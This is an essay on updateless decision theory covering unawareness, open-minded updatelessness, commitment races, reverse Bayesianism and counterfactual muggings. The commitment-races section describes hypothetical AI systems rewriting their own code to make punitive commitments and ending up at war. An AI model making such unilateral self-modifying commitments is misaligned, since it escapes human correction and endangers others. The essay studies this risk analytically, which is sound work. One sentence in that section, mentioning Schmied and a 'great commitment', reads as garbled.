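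The reward matters because people often gain by keeping quiet. Francetich and Schipper (2023), in *Rationalizable screening and disclosure under unawareness*, study a buyer who hasn't thought of some of the costs a supplier might have. Suppliers will tell the buyer about possible high costs, but may not mention that costs could be unusually low. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, find a similar pattern in financial advice. An expert tells an investor about every possibility if the investor has already thought of many of them, and otherwise reveals only some or none.

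Pram and Schipper's procedure covers far more than a list could, but it can only combine what the participants have thought of between them. If no builder has thought of the bomb, the final price will not reflect it. Someone who suspects they have overlooked something may also refuse to take part, for fear of having to help pay for another person's reward.

### A single agent without a court

Maskin and Tirole wrote about two parties and a court. I apply their result to a single agent that binds itself, but that comparison is my own and holds only in part.

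An investor can tell a broker to sell any share that falls to 20% below its purchase price. This order covers frauds, wars and inventions that nobody has yet imagined, because all of them would affect the price. The investor needs some idea of how prices might move, but not a list of the reasons. Similarly, a general commitment can replace a list of particular ones if the agent can forecast what will be at stake and will settle the details honestly later.

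The broker only has to read a price from a screen. Most general commitments, including the promise to do whatever it would have been good to promise, require the agent to fill in the details itself, and it may gain by getting them wrong. The theatre reports honestly because the engineer also knows the value of the machine, loses money if the theatre lies, and can make the theatre pay. A lone agent has no one in the engineer's position, because the earlier self that would have objected to a dishonest reading of the commitment is no longer there.

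In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite model a court that sees whether an unforeseen event has occurred and decides whether to uphold or void the contract. A lone agent has no such court and must decide for itself whether to uphold its commitment, often when it would benefit from voiding it. A friend who agreed to enforce the commitment would face the same difficulty as a lawyer enforcing the general promise, and would also have to refuse any offer to split the fine.

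Predictors cause a further problem, because the best policy for dealing with them isn't welfare-neutral. Suppose an agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1 million in the other, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, but the million may have come from either the predictor or a lottery. The agent's options are worth the same in both cases, but the best policy ex ante is to leave the $1,000 if the million came from the predictor and take both boxes if it came from the lottery. A commitment that mentions only present payoffs can't distinguish these cases, just as the widget contract couldn't take account of an unforeseen colour. It also has to mention where the million came from, which gives an agent that wants the extra $1,000 a reason to persuade itself that it won a lottery.

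An updateless agent wouldn't be tempted to do this, because it would leave the $1,000 without any commitment. Other agents need either to be unusually honest with themselves or to have someone else check their reasoning.

A general commitment can also do harm when something happens that the agent never imagined. According to Dekel and colleagues, the economist David Kreps suggested that people who know they can't foresee everything will want some flexibility, and so will be unwilling to fix all their later actions now. If a computer fault at the stock exchange halves a share's price for one minute, the broker will follow the investor's order and sell at the bottom. An investor who had never imagined such a fault would have had no reason to write an exception for it.

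## A game of Chicken against an opponent never imagined

Choosing a whole policy in advance wouldn't help the investor who never imagined a fault at the stock exchange. Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem when they write that UDT "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations." If an agent later thinks of a new possibility, its earlier self didn't know enough to make all of its decisions.

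Most of the cases so far avoid this difficulty. Alice knew both cards she might draw in the High/Low game, and Nesov's agent already had opinions about coins and forecasters. The merchant in 1700, however, has no opinions about encrypted files.

### Why no agent has a complete prior

A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. This works well if the collection includes the true world, an assumption known as realizability. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent that is part of its world can't count on this. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent. The agent would have no room left to represent the rest of the world, let alone the other ways the world might be.

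Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, avoids the problem because it is defined as separate from its environment. It assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. No computer could run AIXI, so none of these environments contains AIXI itself.

An incomplete prior is still useful for making predictions. Suppose the agent treats each hypothesis as an expert, trusts it in proportion to its probability, and updates by Bayes' rule. Its predictions can then fall behind any expert's by at most a fixed amount, which depends on how much it trusted that expert at the start. With logarithmic scoring, an expert that began with a probability of one in a thousand can beat the agent by at most about ten bits. But this guarantee covers predictions, not actions, and it doesn't help with a possibility that no expert represents. Without realizability,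 the agent's probabilities may also oscillate forever, and it may never learn what causes what.

The assumption that an agent's prior includes the truth is even harder to justify when the agent faces other agents. If two people playing rock-paper-scissors could each predict the other better than chance, and both were trying to win, each would act to make the other's prediction false. Assuming that each player's prior includes the truth about the other can therefore be contradictory as well as impractical.

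### Chicken with a predictor

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility that its prior left out. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). One driver is again named Alice, and the other is a predictor that forecasts her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. Her payoffs are as follows.

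| | Alice dares | Alice swerves |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor swerves | 0 | Between −1 and 0 |
| The predictor dares | −10 | −1 |

Once the predictor has dared, Alice loses less by swerving. But the predictor chooses its move by predicting her response. If she would swerve when dared, it dares and she gets −1. If she would dare, it swerves to avoid a crash. Her best policy is therefore to dare no matter what the predictor does, which gives her 0. As with refusing to pay a careful blackmailer, she never has to carry out the part of the policy that would hurt her.

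Some predictors might dare regardless of Alice's policy. Macé and colleagues call this type crazy, although it includes predictors that dare by mistake or misjudge what Alice will do. Let p be her prior probability of facing this type. Her two main policies are then worth:

> Always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

> Swerve when dared: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1

Alice should swerve when dared if p is above one tenth. If p is one half, always daring is worth −5, which is 4 worse than swerving. If p is one twentieth, it is worth −0.5, which is 0.5 better than swerving.

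In the one-twentieth case, the policy can require Alice to crash knowingly. A normal predictor swerves for a driver who always dares, so if Alice follows this policy and sees the predictor dare, she knows that it is crazy and that daring will cause a crash. An updateless Alice dares anyway. Her choice raises the same objections as taking the box with the visible bomb. But the theory at least gives a definite answer, because she thought of both types of predictor beforehand.

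### When the thought arrives during the game

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never crossed Alice's mind. She plans always to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Instead, it dares. Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her think of the crazy type. (They note that she might instead have begun to doubt her senses.)

She can't use ordinary updating to work out how likely this new type is, because updating only redistributes probability among the possibilities she had already considered. Before the surprise, she was certain that the predictor was normal, so she now needs either a new prior or a reason to do without one.

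A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new thought and sticks to its plan. Alice made her plan before she considered that the predictor might be crazy, so she still dares, and crashes if it is. A closed-minded agent may also be left without instructions, as when a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move they had planned. The player could then choose the permitted plan closest to the old one.

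An *open-minded* updateless agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Macé and colleagues call this *ex ante optimal* open-minded updatelessness.

An open-minded Alice estimates how likely the crazy type was before the predictor moved, without counting the dare as evidence. If she divides her probability equally between the two types, she swerves. If she thinks about how predictors come to exist and gives the crazy type a probability of one twentieth, she dares, just as a closed-minded Alice would. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because the predictor has already dared and swerving now leaves her better off than daring.

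Open-mindedness gives the merchant a way to proceed too. Once he learns what an encrypted file is, he can ask how likely such a ransom demand would have seemed to someone who had the concept, and which response would have been best to adopt. He needn't have thought of computers in 1700, but he does need a way to estimate that likelihood.

### How a normal predictor can profit

In the model, the predictor knows about both types from the beginning and knows how Alice will react when she learns about them. Suppose she would give the crazy type a probability of one half. A normal predictor foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors, revise her prior and swerve. So it dares, and Alice gets −1. If she had been certain to stick to her plan, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

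| What Alice does on seeing a dare and thinking of the crazy type | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if p = 1/20 | Average if p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policies the agent then considers best earn it less against that adversary than the policies it considered best before.

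A closed-minded Alice isn't exploitable, since nothing she thinks of changes what she does. Macé and colleagues also define an *unexploitable* version of open-mindedness, in which an agent revises its policy when it becomes aware of something new, unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case it accepts only the policies it found acceptable before. With a revised prior of one half, this Alice dares, and normal predictors leave her alone. But by the prior she now accepts, daring is worth −5, so she chooses a policy she considers much worse than swerving.

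With that prior, Alice can't be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable, because only swerving is optimal and she would have to dare to avoid exploitation. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can prompt a thought that changes the agent's policy in a way that hurts the agent against that adversary but helps it on average across everyone it might have met. If Alice instead settled on one twentieth, daring would be both optimal and unexploitable.

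Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version and think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. A comparison with an Alice who knew about both types from the start supports their view. If that Alice gave the crazy type a probability of one half, she would also swerve when dared, so normal predictors would dare and she would get −1. The open-minded Alice does just as well. Swerving when dared costs her 1 against a normal predictor and saves her 9 against a crazy one, for an average gain of 4 at even odds.

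### Objections from readers

One reader of the post objected that an agent that can take back a commitment gives up value. In the standard game of Chicken, a driver wins if her opponent knows she can't swerve. On this view, Alice benefits from being able to change her mind only if some opponents are irrational, and that would be a different game.

Macé and colleagues replied that a crazy predictor needn't be irrational. It might prefer a crash to giving way, or it might have committed itself because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. The reader later remarked that a "crazy" opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. This seems to help Macé and colleagues, because an agent that never thought of opponents who commit first has overlooked an ordinary danger.

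The reader also suggested that Alice could allow for her own ignorance from the start. She could put some probability on the catch-all hypothesis that none of the possibilities she has thought of is true, and be more cautious as a result. Macé and his coauthors agreed that she should do this and that it could prevent some bad commitments, but added that she would still have to decide what to do once a particular possibility occurred to her.

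To use a catch-all, Alice also has to estimate each policy's payoff against an opponent she can't describe. If she guesses −10 for daring and −1 for swerving, she should swerve whenever the catch-all has a probability above one in ten. If she thinks an unimagined opponent is as likely to punish swerving as daring, the catch-all gives her no reason for caution. Like the theatre's contract for an unknown machine, a catch-all helps only someone who can forecast what will be at stake.

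*Unintended Consequences* (2026) makes a related distinction in a model of agents that learn cause and effect by experimenting. An agent that knew which causal models it had left out could give them a small probability, but one that knows only that it has left something out can't do this. Even an agent that has repeatedly had to abandon its beliefs may otherwise treat its latest set of models as complete.

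The reader's other argument was that people can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. If Alice expects to become more confident that her opponent is crazy, she should be more confident already. This is correct for possibilities she has considered. But at the start of the game she has no expectation about crazy predictors, so she can't use the principle to decide what to do when she thinks of them.

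### The race to commit early

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a pressure on agents like Alice to choose a policy before thinking harder about possible opponents. If two drivers care only about the consequences of their actions, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other sees this and swerves. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. If both throw out their wheels without knowing that the other has done the same, they crash.

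An agent loses the race to commit first if it learns of the other's commitment while it can still adapt to it, so "first" need not mean earliest in time. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which players do better as a group if they keep going, but each has an incentive to stop first. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, yet each can gain by committing while it still knows little.

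Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent in the race also gains by doing it early. Macé and colleagues worry that the first highly capable AI systems might adopt an updateless policy before thinking of important possibilities, such as other agents' ideas of fairness.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Mathematical theories differ on how to divide the gains from a bargain. One system counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Neither allowed for an opponent like the other. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they end up at war.

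People seldom fight ruinous battles over threats today, but Kokotajlo argues that programs could be more dangerous. A program can make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and can make it credible more easily than a person can. Reputation may also restrain programs less. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, but once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution couldn't bind anyone. Schmied asks readers to make much the same resolution immediately in the great commitment.

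A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, at first argued that a superintelligent system could resist such pressure by refusing to simulate its rival until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that the proposal can stop a slight overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

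Open-mindedness relieves part of the pressure to commit early, because an agent can keep thinking of new possibilities while retaining some of the advantages of an updateless policy. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that it also starts a new race. If agents revise their priors whenever someone surprises them, a rival can deliberately commit to an outrageous strategy. The others learn of it, decide they should have given it substantial probability, and conclude that the best commitment would have been to give in. The threat can therefore influence an updateless agent as a new idea, even though the agent refuses to treat it as evidence.

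Macé and colleagues answered that rivals have an incentive to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to be aware of anyway. Kokotajlo asked why this was any better than ordinary exploitation, in which a person who gives in to threats receives more of them. But Kokotajlo allowed that a revised prior may be harder to manipulate than an updated belief, since a familiar kind of threat raises no possibility the agent hasn't already considered and so gives it no reason to revise its prior.

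The answer from Macé and his coauthors works if the rival's prompting leaves the agent aware of everything relevant. But a rival may prompt selectively, like the suppliers in *Rationalizable screening and disclosure under unawareness* who mention possible high costs and keep quiet about low ones. Suppose that half of all predictors are normal, a quarter are crazy and a quarter pay Alice 20 for having a policy of always daring. If she knew about all three types, always daring would be worth ¼ × (−10) + ¼ × 20 = 2.5, and swerving when dared would be worth no more than 0. If a normal predictor makes her aware of the crazy type but not the paying one, she will give the crazy type a probability of one third and swerve, which is worse for her than what she would have done with full awareness.

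An open-minded agent that feared such tricks might want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest three reasons for doing so: open-mindedness may take more computation, the agent may fear being led to beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or others may respond better to a fixed policy because they can simulate it more easily. But becoming closed-minded is itself a precommitment, and the agent has to judge that the protection will be worth more than any useful thoughts it might have later, without knowing what those thoughts will be.

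### How much probability to give a new idea

Alice's choice now depends on whether she thinks the crazy type should have had a probability above one in ten. Macé and colleagues don't say what that probability should have been. They assume some theory of how an agent should set its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø put forward a popular proposal called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this proposal, when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility and learns nothing else, the ratios between its probabilities for the old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose Alice had distinguished two sorts of normal predictor, cautious and bold, and given them probabilities of three quarters and one quarter. If she now gives the crazy type one fifth, the cautious sort should get three fifths and the bold sort one fifth, which preserves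 the ratio of three to one.

The rule doesn't require Alice to give the crazy type one fifth. She could give it one half or one twentieth, as long as she divided the remainder three to one. In the original game, she had only one type in mind, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule doesn't help her decide whether to dare or swerve.

Reverse Bayesianism can also be wrong about the old possibilities. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2024), repeats a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A guest in a shared flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, a tenant, and so gives "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" a probability of one half each. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. If the ratio between the two probabilities has to remain one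 to one, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

Some versions of the rule avoid this result by applying only to possibilities that exclude each other. Pettigrew has a counterexample to those too. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics assigns a probability of one third each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. They then learn of two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. They might reasonably assign one quarter to each of the four positions, as they would have done had they known of all four from the start. Jan is then twice as likely to be a liberal as a centrist, although the two were equally likely before.

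*Rationalizable screening and disclosure under unawareness* points out another problem in strategic settings. An opponent may have deliberately expanded someone's awareness, and keeping the old ratios could then conflict with what that person knows about the opponent's incentives. The model therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to types that the newly informed person can't rule out. It also assumes "wariness", which means giving some probability to some of the new types. Wariness would stop Alice from dismissing crazy predictors altogether, but it would still let her settle on one twentieth.

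Pettigrew looks for a better rule by adapting six established arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating to cases of growing awareness. The original arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but the adapted versions support three different rules for new ideas.

| What the adapted argument considers | What it requires when awareness grows |
|---|---|
| Which plan for changing one's beliefs has the best expected results | Nothing |
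| Whether a plan guarantees a loss that another would have avoided | The old probabilities must be a weighted average of those the agent might adopt later |
| Which new beliefs are best, judged by the old ones | If an old possibility divides into finer ones, keep its total probability; if a wholly new possibility appears, nothing |

An agent can't compare plans for responding to ideas it hasn't had, so arguments about expected results don't require it to adopt any such plan. For example, Alice can't consider how she would respond to the idea of a crazy predictor without already having had that idea.

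The weighted-average requirement is very weak. Suppose someone thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. They could plan to lower the left's probability to five twelfths if they learn of a new distinction within the left, and raise it to seven twelfths if they learn of one within the right. These changes look arbitrary, but the requirement permits them because they average out to the original one half. In general, it permits any change if some different discovery would have led to a suitable change in the other direction.

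The requirement to keep an old possibility's total probability unchanged is much stricter, and it would forbid the reasonable change in beliefs about Jan after the discovery of two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew argues that it applies only while the old probabilities retain their authority, meaning that the agent still sees the world through them. New ideas often destroy this authority, since they may make the agent realise that it would have chosen different probabilities had it known all the possibilities from the start. The agent may then choose a new prior and update it on all its evidence.

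An open-minded updateless agent also chooses a new starting prior, but it doesn't then update its policy choice on the evidence. Pettigrew's view explains why Alice may abandon her old certainty that the predictor is normal. She may even have to, since anyone certain that it would swerve would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if it did, and so could lose money but never gain any. But the view doesn't determine whether she should give the crazy type a probability of one half or one twentieth. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to new ideas less often, and less strictly, than responses to new evidence.

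So two open-minded agents might both be rational even if one dares and the other swerves. Alice is also tempted to cheat. With a predictor speeding towards her, she has a strong motive to persuade herself that she should have given crazy predictors a probability above one in ten all along. A normal predictor that foresees this will dare. Philosophers who think that a body of evidence permits only one rational set of probabilities can avoid the indeterminacy, but they still have to say what Alice's probability should be.

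### Making the hypotheses bargain

This approach to updatelessness has a small literature. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists the post by Macé and his coauthors and two later posts by Demski. Demski's 2024 post defends the idea, and *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) makes a more concrete proposal, which borrows from Nash's theory of bargaining so that no single prior completely controls the policy.

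In Demski's example, a machine thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will soon find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. Suppose that humans care as much about what the machine would have done if they had valued the other thing as about what it actually does. A policy of always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100 on average. Always making puppies is worth 90, and making whichever thing humans turn out to value is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. A machine following UDT therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

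Under the bargaining rule, the machine's fallback is to do what an updateful agent would do, which here is to give people what they turn out to value. The machine then calculates how much each hypothesis would gain or lose under every other policy, compared with the fallback. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off, it chooses the one with the largest product of gains. The rule excludes always making rainbows because that policy would give the puppy hypothesis 0, compared with 90 under the fallback.

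One reader thought always making rainbows was right, since in this example people care equally about both worlds and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be true if the even odds described what people wanted. But if people have definite values that the machine doesn't yet know, the machine can avoid the risk of ignoring those values completely.

In Alice's game, the rule makes her very cautious. The hypotheses are the two types of predictor. An updateful Alice swerves when dared, so the fallback gives her −1 against either type. Compared with swerving, always daring would gain her 1 against a normal predictor and lose her 9 against a crazy one. The rule therefore has her swerve even if she gives the crazy type a probability of one in a million. At that probability, always daring is worth almost 0 and swerving is worth −1, so she gives up nearly one unit to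 protect herself against an opponent she will almost certainly never meet. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis's gain by its probability, but weighting can't turn Alice's loss against the crazy type into a gain.

Demski also acknowledges that if one hypothesis values exactly the opposite of another, no policy can improve on the fallback for both, so the product of gains can't rise above zero. With a very broad set of hypotheses, every one might have such an opposite, and the bargain would then achieve nothing. The bargain also includes only hypotheses the agent has already thought of. Before the predictor dares, the crazy type isn't among them, so under the rule, as under UDT, Alice should always dare.

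## Repeated mugging on a single coin, and the choice of prior

Alice got into trouble because she had never thought of crazy predictors. An agent that had thought of everything would still need to give each possibility a probability, and it might choose those probabilities badly. Abram Demski explores the consequences in his essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), starting with a counterfactual mugging that repeats forever.

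### The same coin every week

Omega says its fair coin landed tails and asks for $100, as in the ordinary mugging. The agent follows UDT and pays. A week later Omega asks again, citing the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have come every week and given the agent $10,000 each time it predicted that the agent would pay that week on tails. Demski assumes the agent can afford the payments and values every dollar equally, but cares somewhat less about later weeks, which keeps the totals finite.

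Judged from before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 each week, just as in the single mugging, and these values add up because the weeks don't affect each other. By the prior, paying for another week is always better than stopping, so UDT pays for ever. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000, and it would have received $1 million by then if the coin had landed heads.

Demski suspects that many people who would pay once will start to have doubts. In the first few weeks, they may still feel that the coin could easily have landed heads. By the hundredth week, they may feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed. They also can't hope for heads next time, because Omega never tosses a new coin.

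Some readers of the essay didn't see what the repetition added. One compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another thought a lifetime of payments would still be a good bet, but had some doubt about the honesty of anyone who hadn't mentioned the later payments at the start. They have a point, because someone who would hand over $10,000 at once for a $1 million prize on heads has no new reason to refuse when Omega asks for the same sum in instalments. The payer has more time to regret the policy but learns nothing new about the coin. Demski later agreed that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it.

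### A digit of pi

For readers who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi. The idea comes from Wei Dai. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes Dai's version, in which the offer depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd. The agent will be able to calculate the digit by the time it receives the offer, but it has to choose a decision procedure earlier, while it still thinks even and odd are equally likely. At that point it will probably want a procedure that still pays when shown a proof that it has lost.

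Paying is harder to defend when the mugging depends on a digit of pi than when it depends on a coin. It is easy to imagine a world much like ours in which the coin landed the other way, but the digit could not have been different. To work out what Omega would have done, the agent has to reason about a world in which a piece of arithmetic comes out wrong. One reader leaned towards paying in every single-coin mugging and never paying in one about pi, because a different digit would be inconsistent with everything else.

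It is also unclear which moment the agent should judge from. Unlike a coin toss, the digit was never undecided, so the agent can't judge from a time before it had its value. The agent assigns a probability of one half only because it hasn't yet calculated the digit, which a fast computer might do in less than a second. Everyone was once too young to know that the first digit of pi is 3, but few people would pay a mugger because that digit is odd. Another reader suggested that the agent might stop paying on the day it would have found out the digit if Omega had never appeared. That gives a definite answer, but it means that a mathematician who would have calculated the digit sooner owes Omega less than one who would have put it off.

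### Lizard World

Demski's other example requires only one mugging. Discussions of UDT usually assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the story, as if the agent started out with those probabilities and faced the problem immediately. Demski thinks it is more realistic to suppose that the agent has already learned a fair amount over its life and now has good evidence that it faces this problem. To conclude that UDT pays, we must then also assume that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the decision.

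That is a large assumption. Suppose the agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and richly reward anyone whose overall policy agrees with an updateful decision theory. The agent ends up on Earth, where there are no such lizards, and meets Omega. Let q be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. By the prior, refusing Omega is the better policy if

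> q × R > (1 − q) × $4,950

When q is one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough to make the agent refuse Omega. When q is one in a million, the reward has to be about $4.95 billion, but a hypothesis can include a reward that large. An agent whose prior includes such a hypothesis refuses Omega because of the lizards, even though it knows it will never meet them.

The lizards resemble No-mega, who rewarded people for refusing to pay Omega, and a reader gave much the same reply, that the lizards can affect the decision only if the prior gives more weight to worlds that reward updateful behaviour than to worlds that punish it. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but didn't expect all the rewards and punishments to cancel out. Unless someone designed the prior with this danger in mind, imaginary worlds would probably influence the agent in many situations more than its knowledge of its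 own world did.

Leaving lizards out of the prior is difficult, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and one as broad as AIXI's will include some very strange worlds. These worlds usually do little harm to an agent that updates, because evidence gradually eliminates them. But under UDT, a world keeps its full weight in the choice of policy even after the agent has ruled it out.

Wei Dai objected that updating agents face the same difficulty. An updating agent might think it likely that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai thought a reasonable prior would solve the problem in both cases. Demski replied that UDT is considerably worse off, because it has the problem with gods as well as the problem with lizards. This seems right, since the god can mislead an updating agent because no evidence ever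 bears on the matter, but a UDT agent can be misled about the lizards even after the evidence has settled the question.

The example also clarifies what it means to act as one would have committed oneself to act. Someone who signs a contract at thirty can draw on thirty years of experience. A UDT agent acts as if it had signed the contract with only its prior to go on, and that prior may reflect almost no knowledge. So the agent keeps commitments it would have made but didn't, including some that a better-informed agent would be glad not to have made.

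### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that an agent might meet in order to learn what world it is in. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent updated on everything it observed up to time n.

> Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

> Under Eventual Learning, the agent follows UDT at each time t with prior Pₖ, where k = f(t) and f(t) increases without bound.

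An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT will eventually act in a way that its original prior and all its later, better-informed probabilities agree on. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning may keep using old probabilities for a while, for example by updating on everything a year late, but it eventually takes every observation into account.

Learning-UDT is the stricter condition. Because it covers the case n = 0, it implies that the agent eventually behaves like an ordinary UDT agent with its original prior. It also implies Eventual Learning, at least after an initial period, because the agent's decisions come to agree with later and later probabilities. Eventual Learning doesn't imply UDT, because an agent that updated on everything immediately would also satisfy it. Demski says that Eventual Learning and UDT together imply Learning-UDT, but this needs a further assumption, because a decision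 can be best by both the original prior and the latest probabilities without being best by all those in between.

No policy can satisfy Learning-UDT in the endless mugging, because paying every week is best under the original prior and refusing every week is best under the updated probabilities. Eventual Learning requires the agent to stop paying at some point. If it updates a year late, it pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200 and then refuses. It would still pay in muggings based on new coins, provided that Omega asked within a year of each toss. Demski wants agents to learn slowly enough to pay in those cases.

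Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn, and doesn't insist that every rational agent must satisfy it. Still, any agent that applies UDT to a real problem must first have learned what the problem is. Demski leaves open whether a prior could be broad enough for learning and still free of lizards and similar traps.

### The incentive to stop updating

In the essay's dialogue with an imaginary critic in a black suit, the critic's strongest objection is that an agent that updates has a reason to bind itself. In the first week, the agent that updates a year late can foresee that it will stop paying after a year. By the probabilities it is using that week, every missed payment will cost it $4,950, so it would want to hire a lawyer to hold it to the payments, or rewrite itself so that it never updated on the coin. One could avoid this by keeping UDT and choosing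 a prior that excludes endless muggings and lizards. But the critic says that unless reality excludes them too, this amounts to advising people to be delusional.

Demski conceded that reality may contain such things, but replied that the agent's reasons for binding itself are only as good as its prior. Philosophers setting up a decision problem stipulate that the prior describes the situation correctly. A real agent with a broad prior can see that much of it is nonsense, and shouldn't want to preserve the prior's influence forever. Demski added that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would be content to remain one.

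The critic answers that an agent must trust its prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski thinks this holds only when the prior is compared with beliefs that the agent can spell out in full. Before hearing a doctor's opinion about a rash, a patient can expect it to be more accurate than their own. An agent can trust its later beliefs in the same way. The critic suggests treating those later beliefs as one more observation, which the agent can plan for using its prior. But the prior would then have to represent every form the later beliefs might take, and they may be as large as the prior or larger.

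This answer works well where the prior is bad, as in Lizard World, but less well for the coin. The agent's later self knows how the coin landed but still thinks it was fair, so deferring to a better-informed opinion about the odds gives the agent no reason to stop paying. To justify stopping, the agent must let the result change what it does, which someone who pays the first time refuses to do.

A theorem of this kind was missing in 2024, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) then proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent following UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself. For agents that choose whole policies, the proof is short. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on outward behaviour, both policies are worth the same, so the agent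 gains nothing by modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues thought this proof unsatisfying because a real agent can't work out all its decisions in one enormous calculation. They proved a similar result for Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one act at a time, but that result needs stronger assumptions. The agent must be able to judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is.

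A reader of Demski's earlier essay had argued that UDT would probably fail such a test, because a person who programs a machine to do something in a thousand years isn't making the same decision as the machine when it acts. The person's choice may be correlated with those of other humans, and the machine's with those of other advanced machines. Demski replied that any such proof would need an assumption to rule this out. The reader agreed that an assumption could do so but doubted that it would usually hold in practice.

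The theorem supports the critic's claim that an agent that updates late has a reason to bind itself, while a UDT agent in a fair world has none. It doesn't show that the UDT agent's prior is good. *Understanding Trust* itself calls the prior of an agent with limited time to think "terrible", because its early beliefs can be almost anything.

A good enough prior can let UDT take account of evidence without updating. In another mugging from *Understanding Trust*, Omega uses a biased coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then asks for $10 if the coin lands on one side and offers $100 if it lands on the other. UDT takes the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega bases its prediction on them. Suppose ten practice tosses all land on the side that costs the agent money, so the chance that the next toss does too is 11/12. If Omega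 considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten tosses, UDT refuses to pay, because paying is worthwhile only if this chance is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers everything the agent might have seen, and how often it would have paid, UDT pays whatever the practice tosses show.

The machine that had to choose between rainbows and puppies can learn in the same way if people care only about what it actually does. According to *Geometric UDT*, making whichever thing people turn out to value is then worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. UDT goes wrong in the original example because people also care about what the machine would have done if they had valued the other thing.

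### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on agents that are updateless about mathematics, argued in 2024 that for every piece of information, an agent must choose between the benefits of learning and the benefits of commitment. If someone might offer the agent a mugging based on the trillionth digit of pi, for example, the agent has a reason not to let its decisions depend on that digit, so that its possible selves can keep cooperating. But knowing the digit might help it understand mathematics or answer a question on a television quiz.

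If the agent knew that the quiz was the only use for the digit, it could commit to calculate the digit for the quiz and then forget it. If it knew exactly which mugging to expect, it could commit to paying in that one case and use the digit everywhere else. Usually it knows neither, so it has to guess how useful and how dangerous a fact will be before it has learned much about either.

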